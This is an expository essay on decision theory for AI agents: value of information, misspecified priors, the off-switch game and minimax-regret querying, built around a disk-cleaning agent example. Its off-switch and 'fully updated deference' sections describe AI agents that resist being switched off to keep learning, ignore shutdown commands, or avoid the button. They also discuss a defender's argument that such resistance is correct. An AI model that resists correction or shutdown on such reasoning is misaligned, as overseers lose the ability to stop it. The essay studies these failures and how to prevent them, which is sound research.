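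While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so its belief in hell never changes. With ε = 0.01, it remains 99 percent sure that any deviation would be ruinous. Even if deviating would earn the maximum reward of 1 when that belief is wrong, its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so. A disk-cleaning agent that was 99 percent sure that asking a question would get it permanently switched off would reason the same way, and deleting files without asking would never give it evidence against that belief.

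The theorem shows that such priors exist, but not how often a sensible designer would end up with one. It does apply to quite ordinary problems. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI playing any one of several slot machines if that machine's expected reward is above zero.

Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration that does not depend on how valuable the agent expects it to be. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred would be a hypothesis other than hell. If the agent then deviated and received any reward, it would know that it was not in hell. A commenter on the forum post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily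 stupid* proposes that an operator override the agent's controls during a learning phase to force it to try other actions. Either method is dangerous if some deviations really are ruinous.

### Losing to a wrong model

An agent can keep a wrong model forever, even if it compares that model with the true one. Ba (2021) proves this in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* for an agent that attends to all its data and switches to a rival model when the data are sufficiently more probable under the rival, for example 20 times more probable.

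In Ba's example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which costs him 0, 1.5 or 5. His average revenue is his effort plus his talent, multiplied by the demand for art. His talent is really 1 and demand is really 2, so his best effort is 1, which gives him an average payoff of 2.5 after the cost of effort. But he is sure that his talent is 2, and he estimates demand from his sales. At effort 1 his revenue averages 4. He believes this is three times demand, so he infers that demand is only about 1.33, which is too low to justify any effort. He stops trying, his revenue falls to an average of 2, and he concludes that demand is 1. The true values, a talent of 1 and a demand of 2, would produce the same average revenue at zero effort. From then on, more sales data can't distinguish his model from the correct one, and his average payoff stays at 2 instead of 2.5.

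If he instead thinks his talent is 0, more experience corrects the error. At effort 1 he infers a demand of 4 and raises his effort to 2, where he infers a demand of 3 and lowers his effort again. No single figure for demand fits both sets of results, so he eventually adopts the correct model, however reluctant he is to switch. An earlier version of the paper, Ba's *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, gives a similar example in which extreme pessimists about the stock market stay out of it and never learn that they are wrong, while extreme optimists trade and discover their error.

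The general condition for a wrong model to last is that it can lead the agent to a self-confirming equilibrium and keep it there. In such an equilibrium, the agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs correctly predict the results of those actions. To withstand every possible rival, the model must also start with enough probability on the beliefs that support the equilibrium. If the agent switches models at a ratio of 20, that probability must be more than 5 percent. Even then, the theorem establishes only that the wrong model has some chance of lasting.

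An agent might also worry that all its models are wrong. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies such an agent, whose concern fades when a model explains past observations well. The idle artist's model explains his sales perfectly, so this kind of concern would fade even though he still needed it.

### Zero and almost zero

The patient, the artist and the agent afraid of hell each have a wrong model that correctly predicts everything they take in. The model is wrong about records they don't read or actions they don't take, so more data of the same kind cannot expose its errors. The seller with three prices, by contrast, has a model that predicts the wrong profit at every price, but she has no better hypothesis to move to.

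The theories differ more sharply over whether the agent must give the truth a probability of exactly zero. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge that their result may look "knife edge", because the patient attends to anything that might prove useful and would eventually notice her error if she gave the truth even the slightest chance. They reply that zero probability and nearly effortless attention are equally extreme assumptions, which together stand in for a more realistic case where the probability is tiny and attention takes effort.

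In the folder example, an agent that gives the higher rate a chance of one in a billion corrects itself within about twenty folders if it is told about every needed one without asking. If it can find out only by asking, each question carries a penalty of 1 and, by the agent's estimate, saves 0.1, for a net loss of about 0.9. If the higher rate were true, always asking would be worth 199 more per folder than always deleting. But because the agent thinks that rate so unlikely, it would have to expect more than twenty million further folders before asking even one question in order to learn was worthwhile.

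An agent can persist in the error without ruling out the truth. In Leike and Hutter's work, AIXI gives every computable environment some probability but can still avoid exploring because it expects a bad outcome. In Ba's example, the artist's error can persist even though the correct model is available for comparison. Adding the missing possibility to an agent's hypothesis space is therefore enough only if evidence about it arrives without the agent seeking it, or if the agent gives it enough weight to investigate.

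## Keeping the calculation and widening the prior

A defender of the standard theory can accept all of this and still keep the rule "ask if VOI exceeds c". On this view, the disk-cleaning agent fails to ask only because its estimate of p is wrong, and it would ask if it used the true rate of one in five. The remedy is to correct the agent's beliefs, or at least to make them allow for error.

The best argument for this view is that any other query rule is worse by the agent's own estimate. At p = 0.0001, the agent calculates that a rule forcing it to ask loses 0.9 per folder. A designer who imposes such a rule presumably thinks that owners need more than one folder in a thousand, since otherwise asking would not be worth 1. She could give the agent that probability instead, and it would then ask without being forced. Unlike an agent under a blanket rule, it would also ask less when less was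 at stake, and stop asking once the evidence showed that the folders were disposable.

An agent that departs from expected utility may also refuse free information, as Wheeler's cautious bettor does. Neth points out that this can happen under risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent may avoid evidence because it might be misleading.

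Widening the prior is difficult because it means assigning probability to possibilities nobody has thought of. A designer can reserve some probability for "something else", include consequences nobody can yet describe, or start from a prior over every computable world.

### A catch-all hypothesis

Consider the agent that sorts every folder into caches, build leftovers and duplicates. Suppose its designer adds a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", gives it a probability of 0.2 percent, and sets the loss from deletion in that case at 1000. The agent now expects 0.998 × 10 − 0.002 × 1000 = 7.98 from deleting without asking and 9.98 from asking first. Asking is worth 2, so the agent asks.

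The catch-all has a large effect even though its 0.2 percent is a hundred times lower than the true rate of one in five. At the true rate, an agent that asks gets 7 per folder after the question cost, instead of −192. The agent can also now interpret the reply "needed", which it previously gave probability zero.

But a catch-all, unlike an ordinary hypothesis, doesn't imply what the agent would observe if it were true or what each action would then be worth. The designer has to invent both, and the agent's decision depends on what she invents. In the table, the catch-all always has a probability of 0.2 percent.

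| Assumption about the catch-all | VOI | With c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion loses 1000, and the owner's reply always reveals this | 2 | ask |
| Deletion loses only 400 | 0.8 | delete, no question |
| Deletion loses 1000 in four cases out of ten and is harmless in the rest | 0.8 | delete, no question |
| Deletion loses 1000, but the owner's reply reveals this only four times in ten | 0.8 | delete, no question |
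| Deletion loses 100,000 | 9.98 | ask |

The agent has no information that favours one row over another. The designer may have good reasons for her choice, but they come from her own knowledge of disks and their owners.

The probability of the catch-all also has to change with experience, and Bayes' rule can't change it unless the catch-all makes predictions. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, offers a way round this. Someone who can't describe the next new thing can still have beliefs about how often new things turn up. Biologists face this problem when they estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to an undiscovered species. Schipper works out which preferences correspond to the following rule:

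P(next item is of a new kind) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

Here T is the number of items so far and k is the number of kinds among them. θ sets how strongly the agent expects novelty at the start, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much past novelties raise its expectation of more. With α = 0 and θ = 1, the chance of novelty is 1/(T + 1), a rule Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent assumes that owners need every folder of a new kind. Under De Morgan's rule, it asks until it has handled 999 folders of known kinds, when the chance of novelty falls to 0.1 percent and asking no longer has a positive net value. With α at one half, the chance after 999 folders is still 0.25 percent if there are three known kinds and 0.6 percent if there are ten. An agent that has encountered more new kinds therefore keeps asking for longer.

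If the fifth folder is of a new kind, De Morgan's rule gives the next folder a one-in-six chance of being that kind and a one-in-six chance of being another new kind. The odds among the older kinds don't change. Economists call this reverse Bayesianism, and *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as a requirement that the ratio of the probabilities of any two familiar events stay the same after a discovery. For example, if caches, leftovers and duplicates had probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the new kind gets a probability of 10 percent, the older kinds fall to 45, 27 and 18 percent. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine the new kind's probability, but Schipper's rule does.

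The rule assumes that the agent sees what each item was. An agent that deletes a folder without asking may never find out what it was. If the agent counts that folder as another of a known kind, its estimate of novelty will fall without evidence to justify the change.

### Putting a utility on the unknown

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) extends decision theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. Karni and Vierø's earlier work described people who treat their current picture of the world as complete, however often it has proved incomplete.

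Karni and Vierø add one item, x, meaning "none of the above", to the list of known consequences. A state of the world then assigns a consequence, which may be x, to each action. In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines. Each may succeed or fail, so there are four states. If each medicine may also have an unforeseen side effect, there are nine states, and the patient can fully describe only the original four.

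Karni and Vierø infer beliefs from choices, so they consider only bets that someone could settle. A promise to deliver x makes sense only in a state where something new turns up, because if both medicines have familiar results, nobody would know what to deliver. They derive a probability of discovery and a utility for the unknown from preferences over such bets. A low utility represents fear of the unknown, and a high one excitement. A discovery may leave people expecting more surprises or fewer. Mapping a new region leaves less of the Earth to discover, but the discovery of atoms suggested that there was more to learn than people had supposed.

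Suppose the disk-cleaning agent thinks there is a 0.2 percent chance that deletion has an unforeseen consequence. It will ask only if its utility for that consequence is below −500. An agent with the same beliefs and a utility of −300 will delete the folder, and one that finds the unknown exciting will never see a reason to ask. This utility reflects the agent's attitude to what it can't imagine. Karni and Vierø's theory shows that such an attitude can be coherent, but it may have little to do with what the agent's deletions will destroy.

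### Every computable world

A universal prior avoids the problem of empty hypotheses by including every detailed hypothesis that a computer could simulate. In Ray Solomonoff's version, a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of about 2^−ℓ, so simpler worlds are more probable. If a computable process generates the agent's observations, the agent's predictions of the next observation will eventually be about as good as if it had known that process from the start.

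Yet the agent may still give the truth too little weight to ask about it. Suppose two programs fit everything the agent has seen, but this folder is disposable in the first and needed by its owner in the second. If the second program is nine bits longer, it gets about 0.2 percent of the weight and the agent asks. With one more bit, it gets just under 0.1 percent and the agent deletes the folder. Program lengths depend on the programming language the designer chooses, and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show how badly an agent can behave under an unlucky choice. Predicting its observations well also doesn't lead the agent to gather more of them.

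No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, and approximations raise their own problems. Neth notes that exact Bayesian updating is intractable even in ordinary networks of discrete variables, and that with continuous variables it is not always computable. Carey expects designers to rely on many heuristics instead. Each would have to be free of bugs and allow the agent to learn whatever turned out to matter.

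### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Bayesians often reply that the choice of prior matters less and less as evidence accumulates. Under fairly general conditions, an agent is certain that its beliefs will converge to the truth. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this certainty is a defect. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

Belot begins with cases where convergence is easy. If a process, such as tossing a coin or rolling a die, has a fixed, finite list of possible outcomes, an agent will learn the true chances as long as it gives some probability to every neighbourhood of possible values. This supports widening the prior. An agent that knows every kind of folder, and sees what kind each one was, only needs to avoid ruling out any combination of frequencies.

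When the list of possible outcomes is infinite, the same open-mindedness is not enough. Belot cites a result by the statistician David Freedman. For any two hypotheses about the chances, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet makes the agent ever more confident of the second when the first is true. Some priors succeed whatever the truth is, but they are atypical in a standard mathematical sense. A disk on which new kinds of folder might keep appearing forever is closer to this case than to the coin.

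Belot's main example is a question that no finite amount of data can settle. Suppose an agent learns, one folder at a time, whether each owner needed the folder, and wants to know whether there is a point after which no owner needs one. The agent is open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some further run of folders would make it think this more likely than not, and another would make it think the opposite. An adversary can then keep it from ever settling on an answer by showing it folders until it says yes, more folders until it says no, and so on forever. Belot proves that an open-minded agent fails on typical sequences, and that every prior, open-minded or not, fails on infinitely many, so adjusting the prior to handle some of these sequences always leaves infinitely many others on which it fails.

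Methods that don't use Bayes' rule face the same difficulty. But a Bayesian agent also gives probability zero to the whole set of sequences on which it will fail, so the ceiling on VOI means it would place no value on protection against such a failure.

Belot considers two replies. To the reply that the failures are far-fetched, like the hypothesis that an evil demon is deceiving us, he answers that they are ordinary sequences of data, in a problem where observation eventually rules out every false sequence. To the reply that rational agents should not be open-minded about such questions, he answers that someone watching a system that may be either chaotic or periodic has good reason to be, and that a related problem affects every prior. A Bayesian who forecasts the chance of snow each day is certain that, in the long run, the forecasts will roughly match how often it snows, both on days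 when the forecast is at least 50 percent and on other days. For typical sequences of weather, this is false.

Much of the later debate is about what "typical" should mean. *Pride and Probability* (2023) notes that what is typical in the probabilistic sense is often not typical in the topological sense, which is the one Belot uses. In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga replies that a Bayesian can doubt her own convergence if she gives up countable additivity, the requirement that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the supposedly modest beliefs this permits are deceptive.

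A more practical reply is that no agent handles infinitely many folders. Over the next thousand folders, a Bayesian agent can easily give some probability to being wrong. That removes much of the paradox, but the agent also loses the guarantee, because long-run convergence doesn't limit the damage in the first thousand. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* points out that convergence results apply only if the assumptions behind the initial prior are correct, and that under the standard theory an agent has no way to revise those assumptions if they start to look wrong.

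### The off-switch game

In AI research, the best-known version of the orthodox view is *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot has a plan whose value to a person is U. The robot wants to maximise value for her but doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

Carrying out the plan has an expected value of E[U], and switching off has a value of 0. So without consulting her, the best the robot can do is max(E[U], 0). If it waits, and she is rational and knows U, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot then gets U or 0, whichever is larger. Its incentive to wait is therefore

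Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the VOI of a perfect answer. For the folder, U is 10 with probability 1 − p and −1000 with probability p, so Δ is 10(1 − p) − max(10 − 1010p, 0), the same VOI as in the first table.

Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain of U, the two terms are equal and Δ is zero, but Δ becomes small well before the robot is certain. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10. With a standard deviation of 10, Δ is about 0.83. Halving the standard deviation reduces Δ to about 0.04, and halving it again reduces Δ to about 0.00002.

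Hadfield-Menell and colleagues emphasise that a robot will wait even if it is highly confident that its plan is good. But waiting carries no penalty in their basic game, and the agent with p = 0.0001 would also ask if asking carried no penalty.

They also consider a person who makes mistakes. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

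where π(U) is the chance that she allows a plan of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first is the benefit of her tending to allow better plans more often, and it shrinks with the robot's uncertainty. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is sure of what it should do, and has little reason to offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result: if the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

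Designers can't solve the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the result of a correct Bayesian calculation. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. This fits the orthodox view that accurate beliefs are best, but it also means the designer has to know how uncertain the robot should be.

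Several later papers examine how far the result extends. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, in which a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to learn. The paper requires the robot to pursue its objectives effectively without blocking or triggering the shutdown mechanism. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will respond properly to shutdown requests under four conditions, including that it knows what the person has observed. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and co-authors showed that even an agent with the right goals may resist shutdown if one side has private information.

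Neth sees a general dilemma here. With strong assumptions about how an agent reasons, one can prove that it will defer, but real agents may not satisfy those assumptions. Weaker assumptions apply to more agents, but little can be proved from them.

### Robots with the wrong reward function

The robot in the off-switch game is unsure about U, but the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Carey constructs games in which the robot's uncertainty can leave out the truth. In one, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to her, and she knows which. One time in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot think the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It correctly regards the two possibilities as equally likely, but both values exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she says and however much it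 learns about which possibility holds.

She loses 50 this way in 5 percent of games, an average of 2.5 per game. She can gain at most 2 in the other games, so no strategy gives her a positive expected payoff. Giving the robot an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot values being off at 0 and continuing at 2 or 54.

Programming the robot to obey every shutdown command does help. She can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives her an average of 0.9. But the robot will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can, because it knows she sometimes presses the button by mistake. Carey then tries rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. With a large reward, even a working robot always shuts down, and she gains nothing. If the reward equals what the robot expects from continuing, the robot is indifferent to avoiding the button, so it will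 do so for any trivial benefit, such as reusing the button's hardware.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that an uncertain agent will defer only until it has learned enough, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is and has reason to learn it, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

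Uncertainty about people's goals may not be enough to make an AI accept being switched off. Suppose an AI thinks that people have one of three goals, each equally likely. It achieves a value of 10 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues a wrong one. If people switch it off and pursue their goal themselves, they achieve 6. Choosing a goal at random has an expected value of about 3.3, so the AI prefers being switched off to acting at once. But if it can stay on and watch people until it knows their goal, it expects 10, so it will resist being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, noting that their result assumes the off switch is the robot's only source of information about U.

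If one of the three goals is correct and the AI learns properly, it will achieve 10, and switching it off would lose 4. A defender of the off-switch approach can therefore reply that the AI is right to resist, and that the objection holds only when the true goal is missing from the prior. In that case, the AI becomes sure of a wrong goal and achieves 0, while people would have achieved 6. The defender can blame this failure on the misspecified prior and argue that such a prior would cause trouble for almost any design.

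The reply is correct, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have made this kind of mistake. Obedience that depends on a good prior offers little protection when the designers get the prior wrong. The approach is more promising if the AI remains uncertain for a long time, since its designers could use that time to improve its model of human preferences.

### Broader priors and tests of the model

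One response is to include many more possible goals in the prior. Milli and colleagues found that a robot that considers irrelevant features still eventually gets as much value as possible from acting on its own judgment, but one that omits relevant features may do worse than if it had followed orders. They therefore recommend using the more complex model when in doubt. Carey's worry that this would be computationally hopeless looks less serious than it did in 2017. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that helps people build things in Minecraft. Its hypothesis space contains more than 10^400 possible goals, but its designers still chose what kinds of goal to include.

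Another response is to test whether the hypothesis space fits what people do. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey every order for a fixed number of rounds. For each order, the robot finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action under those preferences. If it would often have chosen differently, people are giving orders that none of its hypotheses can explain, and the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgment. In simulations with ten trial orders, robots that lacked relevant features did better with the test than without it, and robots with the right features did no worse.

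The test relies on the robot choosing the preferences that best fit each order, without using a prior. A robot with a strong prior might reject an order it could explain, and Milli and colleagues don't know of an equally simple test for a fully Bayesian robot. The trial period also departs from the orthodox rule, because the robot obeys throughout it whether or not it expects to learn anything useful.

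Carey describes a robot that passes the test but can't distinguish between two actions, one good and one bad, and represents both as the same action, a. The person always orders the good one, but the robot only sees her ordering a, as it predicted, and concludes that its model is perfect. When the trial ends, it chooses a and always performs the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown commands forever.

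Later tests have similar limits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) has a robot estimate how well its hypotheses explain a person's actions. The paper acknowledges that a wrong set of hypotheses may explain her actions fairly well, so that the robot mistakes its error for slight noise. A robot with a larger hypothesis space needs more varied data to detect the problem. Even when the fit is poor, the robot can't tell whether the error is in its hypotheses about her goals or in its model of how she acts on them.

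*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) uses geometry instead. Each correction from a person eliminates part of the initial set of hypotheses. If the truth lies outside that set, the remaining region shrinks towards the set's boundary, so the robot stops and reports a problem when the region's centre gets very close to that boundary. This works only if people keep correcting the robot. A disk-cleaning agent that deletes folders without asking gets no corrections, so its set of hypotheses doesn't shrink.

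Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all wrong. *The Oversight Game* reports a 2025 proposal by Nayebi that ranks an agent's objectives in strict order of priority and provably meets criteria for accepting correction, without requiring the agent to be uncertain about anyone's preferences. Under either approach, the agent's obedience does not depend on how much it expects to learn.

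## Asking by minimax regret

The disk-cleaning agent's estimate of p is the input most likely to be wrong when it matters, but its designer can usually say roughly how bad a wrongful deletion would be. So the agent could decide whether to ask by comparing only payoffs, without using p. It would then make the same decision whether it estimated p at 0.2, 0.0001 or 0.

### Worst payoffs and worst regrets

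In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald treated decisions without reliable probabilities as games against nature. His minimax rule chooses the action whose worst outcome is the least bad. For the folder, the worst payoff is −1000 from deleting, 0 from leaving and −1 from asking, since asking lowers the payoff by 1 and gains nothing if the owner needs the folder. An agent following Wald's rule therefore leaves every folder alone without asking. *Minimax and the Value of Information* (Sadler, 2012) recounts how Leonard Savage objected to results like this. He gave an example in which someone following the rule would ignore even "extensive" information, and suggested applying the rule to regret instead.

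Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret over a set of possible states or models is smallest. The regrets for the folder are as follows.

| | If disposable | If needed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Delete with probability 10/1010, otherwise leave | 9.90 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| Ask, then follow the owner's answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

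Deleting about 1 percent of the time does slightly better than always leaving, because it raises the regret in one state and lowers it in the other until the two are equal. But asking has a regret of only 1 in either state, so the agent always asks. It would still always ask if the regret of asking were anything below 9.9.

The size of the loss hardly affects this threshold. If a wrongful deletion lost 400 instead of 1000, the threshold would be 9.76. If it lost a million, the threshold would still be just under 10, because the agent can limit its regret to 10 by leaving the folder. With the catch-all hypothesis, by contrast, reducing the loss to 400 was enough to stop the agent from asking.

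### Why 9.9 is also the largest VOI

This threshold matches the peak VOI in the first section. To see why the two figures agree, let x be the probability that the agent deletes the folder without asking. Its expected regret is

1000 · x · p + 10 · (1 − x) · (1 − p)

Suppose the agent chooses x to minimize expected regret, and an opponent, "nature", chooses p to maximize it. If nature moves first, the agent sees p and picks the better pure action, so its expected regret is the smaller of 1000p and 10(1 − p). This is also the VOI of the owner's answer, since that answer is perfect. Nature's best choice is p = 10/1010, which gives 9.90. If the agent moves first, nature picks the state with the larger regret, so the agent faces the larger of 1000x and 10(1 − x) and does best with x = 10/1010, which also gives 9.90.

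Moving second can never hurt a player, so one might expect the order to matter. John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that it doesn't in a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain and both can randomise. Writing r(a, s) for the regret of action a in state s, this means that for any finite set of actions and states,

max over priors P of minₐ Σₛ P(s) · r(a, s) = min over mixtures of actions of maxₛ (expected regret in s)

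The left side is the largest VOI a perfect answer has under any prior, and the right side is the minimax regret of acting without it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Minimax Procedures* calls nature's choice of P by its standard name, the least favourable prior. So when the answer is perfect, an agent following the rule asks whenever at least one prior would make the question worth asking.

The agent chooses like a Bayesian with p set at 0.0099, but that figure comes from the payoffs rather than from a belief about how often owners need their folders. If a wrongful deletion lost only 100, the least favourable p would be about 0.09, even though owners would need their folders no more often. The same dependence on payoffs appears in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025), which studies how to choose between several treatments after a trial. The least favourable prior there puts exactly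 one point in each region where a particular treatment is best. The equality has an older counterpart in prediction problems. According to *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024), a forecaster's minimax error equals the most information that the data could carry about the unknown quantity under any prior.

The equality fails for imperfect answers. The answer from the colleague who is right nine times in ten has a VOI of up to 7.9, again at p = 0.0099. But asking the colleague lowers the agent's largest regret only from 9.90 to 9.17, before counting the question cost. Once the agent has the answer, the least favourable prior shifts to p of about 0.083. Minimax regret therefore doesn't always lead to more questions. At a question cost of 1, the minimax-regret agent doesn't ask the colleague, while an ordinary agent with p = 0.005 values the same answer at 3.5 and asks.

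### What a misspecified agent would pay

Economists who study people with wrong beliefs have to explain why those people don't buy better data. In *Rational Misspecification*, Eilat and Eliaz (2025) observe that such people can't calculate what the data are worth, because they have no objective prior over the models that might be correct. Eilat and Eliaz therefore derive an upper limit on what someone would pay for the data.

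The person starts with a subjective model, which gives the probability of each consequence of each action, and plans the action a* that is best under it. Someone then offers data that could lead to a new model. The person doesn't know which, but it has to be consistent with what the person already knows. Call the set of such models G. For each model g in G, the regret from keeping the planned action is

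R(g) = maxₐ E_g[u(a, y)] − E_g[u(a*, y)]

where y is the consequence and both expectations use g. The upper bound on willingness to pay is the supremum of R(g) over G, meaning the largest value it takes or approaches. Eilat and Eliaz don't say how people combine the regrets from different models. They assume only that the combined figure never exceeds the regret under the worst single model. Someone who declines data that cost more than the bound is, in their terms, "rationally misspecified".

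The disk-cleaning agent with p at 0.0001 plans to delete the folder. Its knowledge doesn't rule out a model in which the owner certainly needs this folder, and under that model deleting it yields −1000 and leaving it yields 0. Eilat and Eliaz's bound is therefore 1000. It differs from the minimax regret of 9.9 because Eilat and Eliaz hold the planned action fixed while they search for the worst model. Minimax regret lets the agent change its plan first, and the agent can almost eliminate the risk of losing 1000 by leaving the folder alone. Eilat and Eliaz acknowledge that people might change their plans when offered information, and that their bound may then be "too permissive".

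The bound identifies prices the agent would certainly refuse, but it is not a rule for when to ask. An agent that paid any price up to 1000 might spend 900 on a question when it could have left the folder alone and given up at most 10.

The agent's existing knowledge can sharply reduce the bound. Suppose the agent knows from a reliable survey that owners need at most one in 200 folders of this kind, and someone offers to tell it the exact rate. Deleting is best at every rate up to 0.0099, so the bound is zero. The bound is still 1000 for an answer about this particular folder.

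#### A bidder who overlooks adverse selection

In one of Eilat and Eliaz's applications, a buyer bids for an object whose quality only the seller knows. Quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the seller accepts any bid above it. The object is worth b times its quality to the buyer, with b between 1 and 2. The buyer gets the object only when its quality is below his bid, so every positive bid loses money on average. But he has seen only separate records of qualities and asking prices, and assumes they are unrelated. He therefore expects average quality whatever he bids, and offers b/4.

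He can now buy records that show asking prices separately for the better and worse halves of the objects. He doesn't know what those prices are, but together they must match the overall distribution he has already seen. Within that constraint, his regret is largest if a slightly higher bid would attract only sellers of better objects, or if a slightly lower bid would lose only sellers of worse objects. In both cases the bound is b²/64.

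With b = 1.6, he bids 0.4 and the bound is 0.04. His actual average loss is 0.032 per auction. With the new records, he would bid 0.2 and lose 0.008, so they are worth 0.024 to him. He might buy them at a price of 0.03, which is more than they are worth, but he would certainly decline at 0.05.

Even a regret-based bound can be higher for people who don't need the information. Eilat and Eliaz also consider people deciding whether to take a useless food supplement, which many of them wrongly believe improves health. Those who take it can regret at most its cost, while those who don't can regret missing a large benefit. If good health is worth 1 and the supplement costs 0.3, the bound is 0.3 for those who take it and 0.45 for those who don't. A few consultants selling the truth would therefore sell it only to people who are already right not to take the supplement.

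#### When the bound is zero

Suppose one action always pays 2 and another pays either 3 or 1. Someone has tried each action once, judges each by its average payoff so far, and can pay to try both again. If the risky action paid 3 the first time, its average after two trials will be 3 or 2, which is never below the safe action's average. If it paid 1, its average will be 1 or 2, which is never above it. No result of a second trial can give this person a reason to switch, so the bound is zero.

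Eilat and Eliaz prove that in their two-action games this happens for everyone exactly when the safe action has a constant payoff and the other action is a spread of it with the same midpoint. Their decision maker considers only one more trial at a time. After an initial payoff of 3, two further payoffs of 1 would lower the average to 5/3 and justify a switch, but the first alone would not, so the decision maker won't pay for it. A disk-cleaning agent that needed two complaints to change its mind would have the same reason not to look for one.

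### Choosing which question to ask

With one folder, the only decision is whether to ask. A system that recommends products or plans actions for someone usually has thousands of questions it could ask, and it can use regret to choose among them.

*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) develops such a method for recommending products. The system starts with upper and lower bounds on how much the user values combinations of features. It finds the product with the smallest maximum regret over all preferences within those bounds. If that regret is acceptably low, it recommends the product. Otherwise it asks the user whether one of the values lies above the midpoint of its range, uses the answer to narrow the range, and repeats the calculation.

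The simplest strategy always asks about the value with the widest range. It guarantees steady progress, but it wastes questions on combinations of features that no available product has. A better strategy considers only the values that affect the current recommendation or the adversary's preferred alternative, and asks about the one with the widest range. In a car-rental problem with about 62 billion combinations of features, this strategy reduced the maximum regret from 18 percent of the best achievable value to under 2 percent after 80 questions, and to almost zero within 160. In a real-estate problem, about 120 questions reduced it from 40 percent to under 5 percent. The simulated users always answered correctly, and their true preferences lay within the initial bounds.

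Boutilier and colleagues argue that reasonable priors over the preferences of a wide range of people are hard to construct, while bounds are easier to obtain. They also note that a choice that is good on average may be little comfort to a user for whom it turns out badly. In procurement, clients had objected to missing possible savings even when this was unlikely, and wanted a guaranteed limit on what they might lose.

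*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extends the method to sequences of actions. In a Markov decision process, each action earns a reward and moves the agent to a new state with some probability. Here the agent knows the probabilities but has only bounds on the rewards. It asks about rewards that could affect its plan or the adversary's, giving priority to those it would collect often.

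In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a near-optimal plan after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions helped prove how good that plan was. About 68 percent of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remained at the end, because most of it did not affect what to do. In a problem of allocating computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action, regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The questions covered 12 percent of the combinations, compared with 68 percent when Regan and Boutilier chose questions by worst-case payoff.

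*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies minimax regret to a problem closer to the folder example. A robot has a task but doesn't know which features of its surroundings it may change. For example, it might dirty a carpet or move a box that holds something fragile. The robot leaves all such features unchanged unless the user permits otherwise, and it can ask the user only once, about at most k features.

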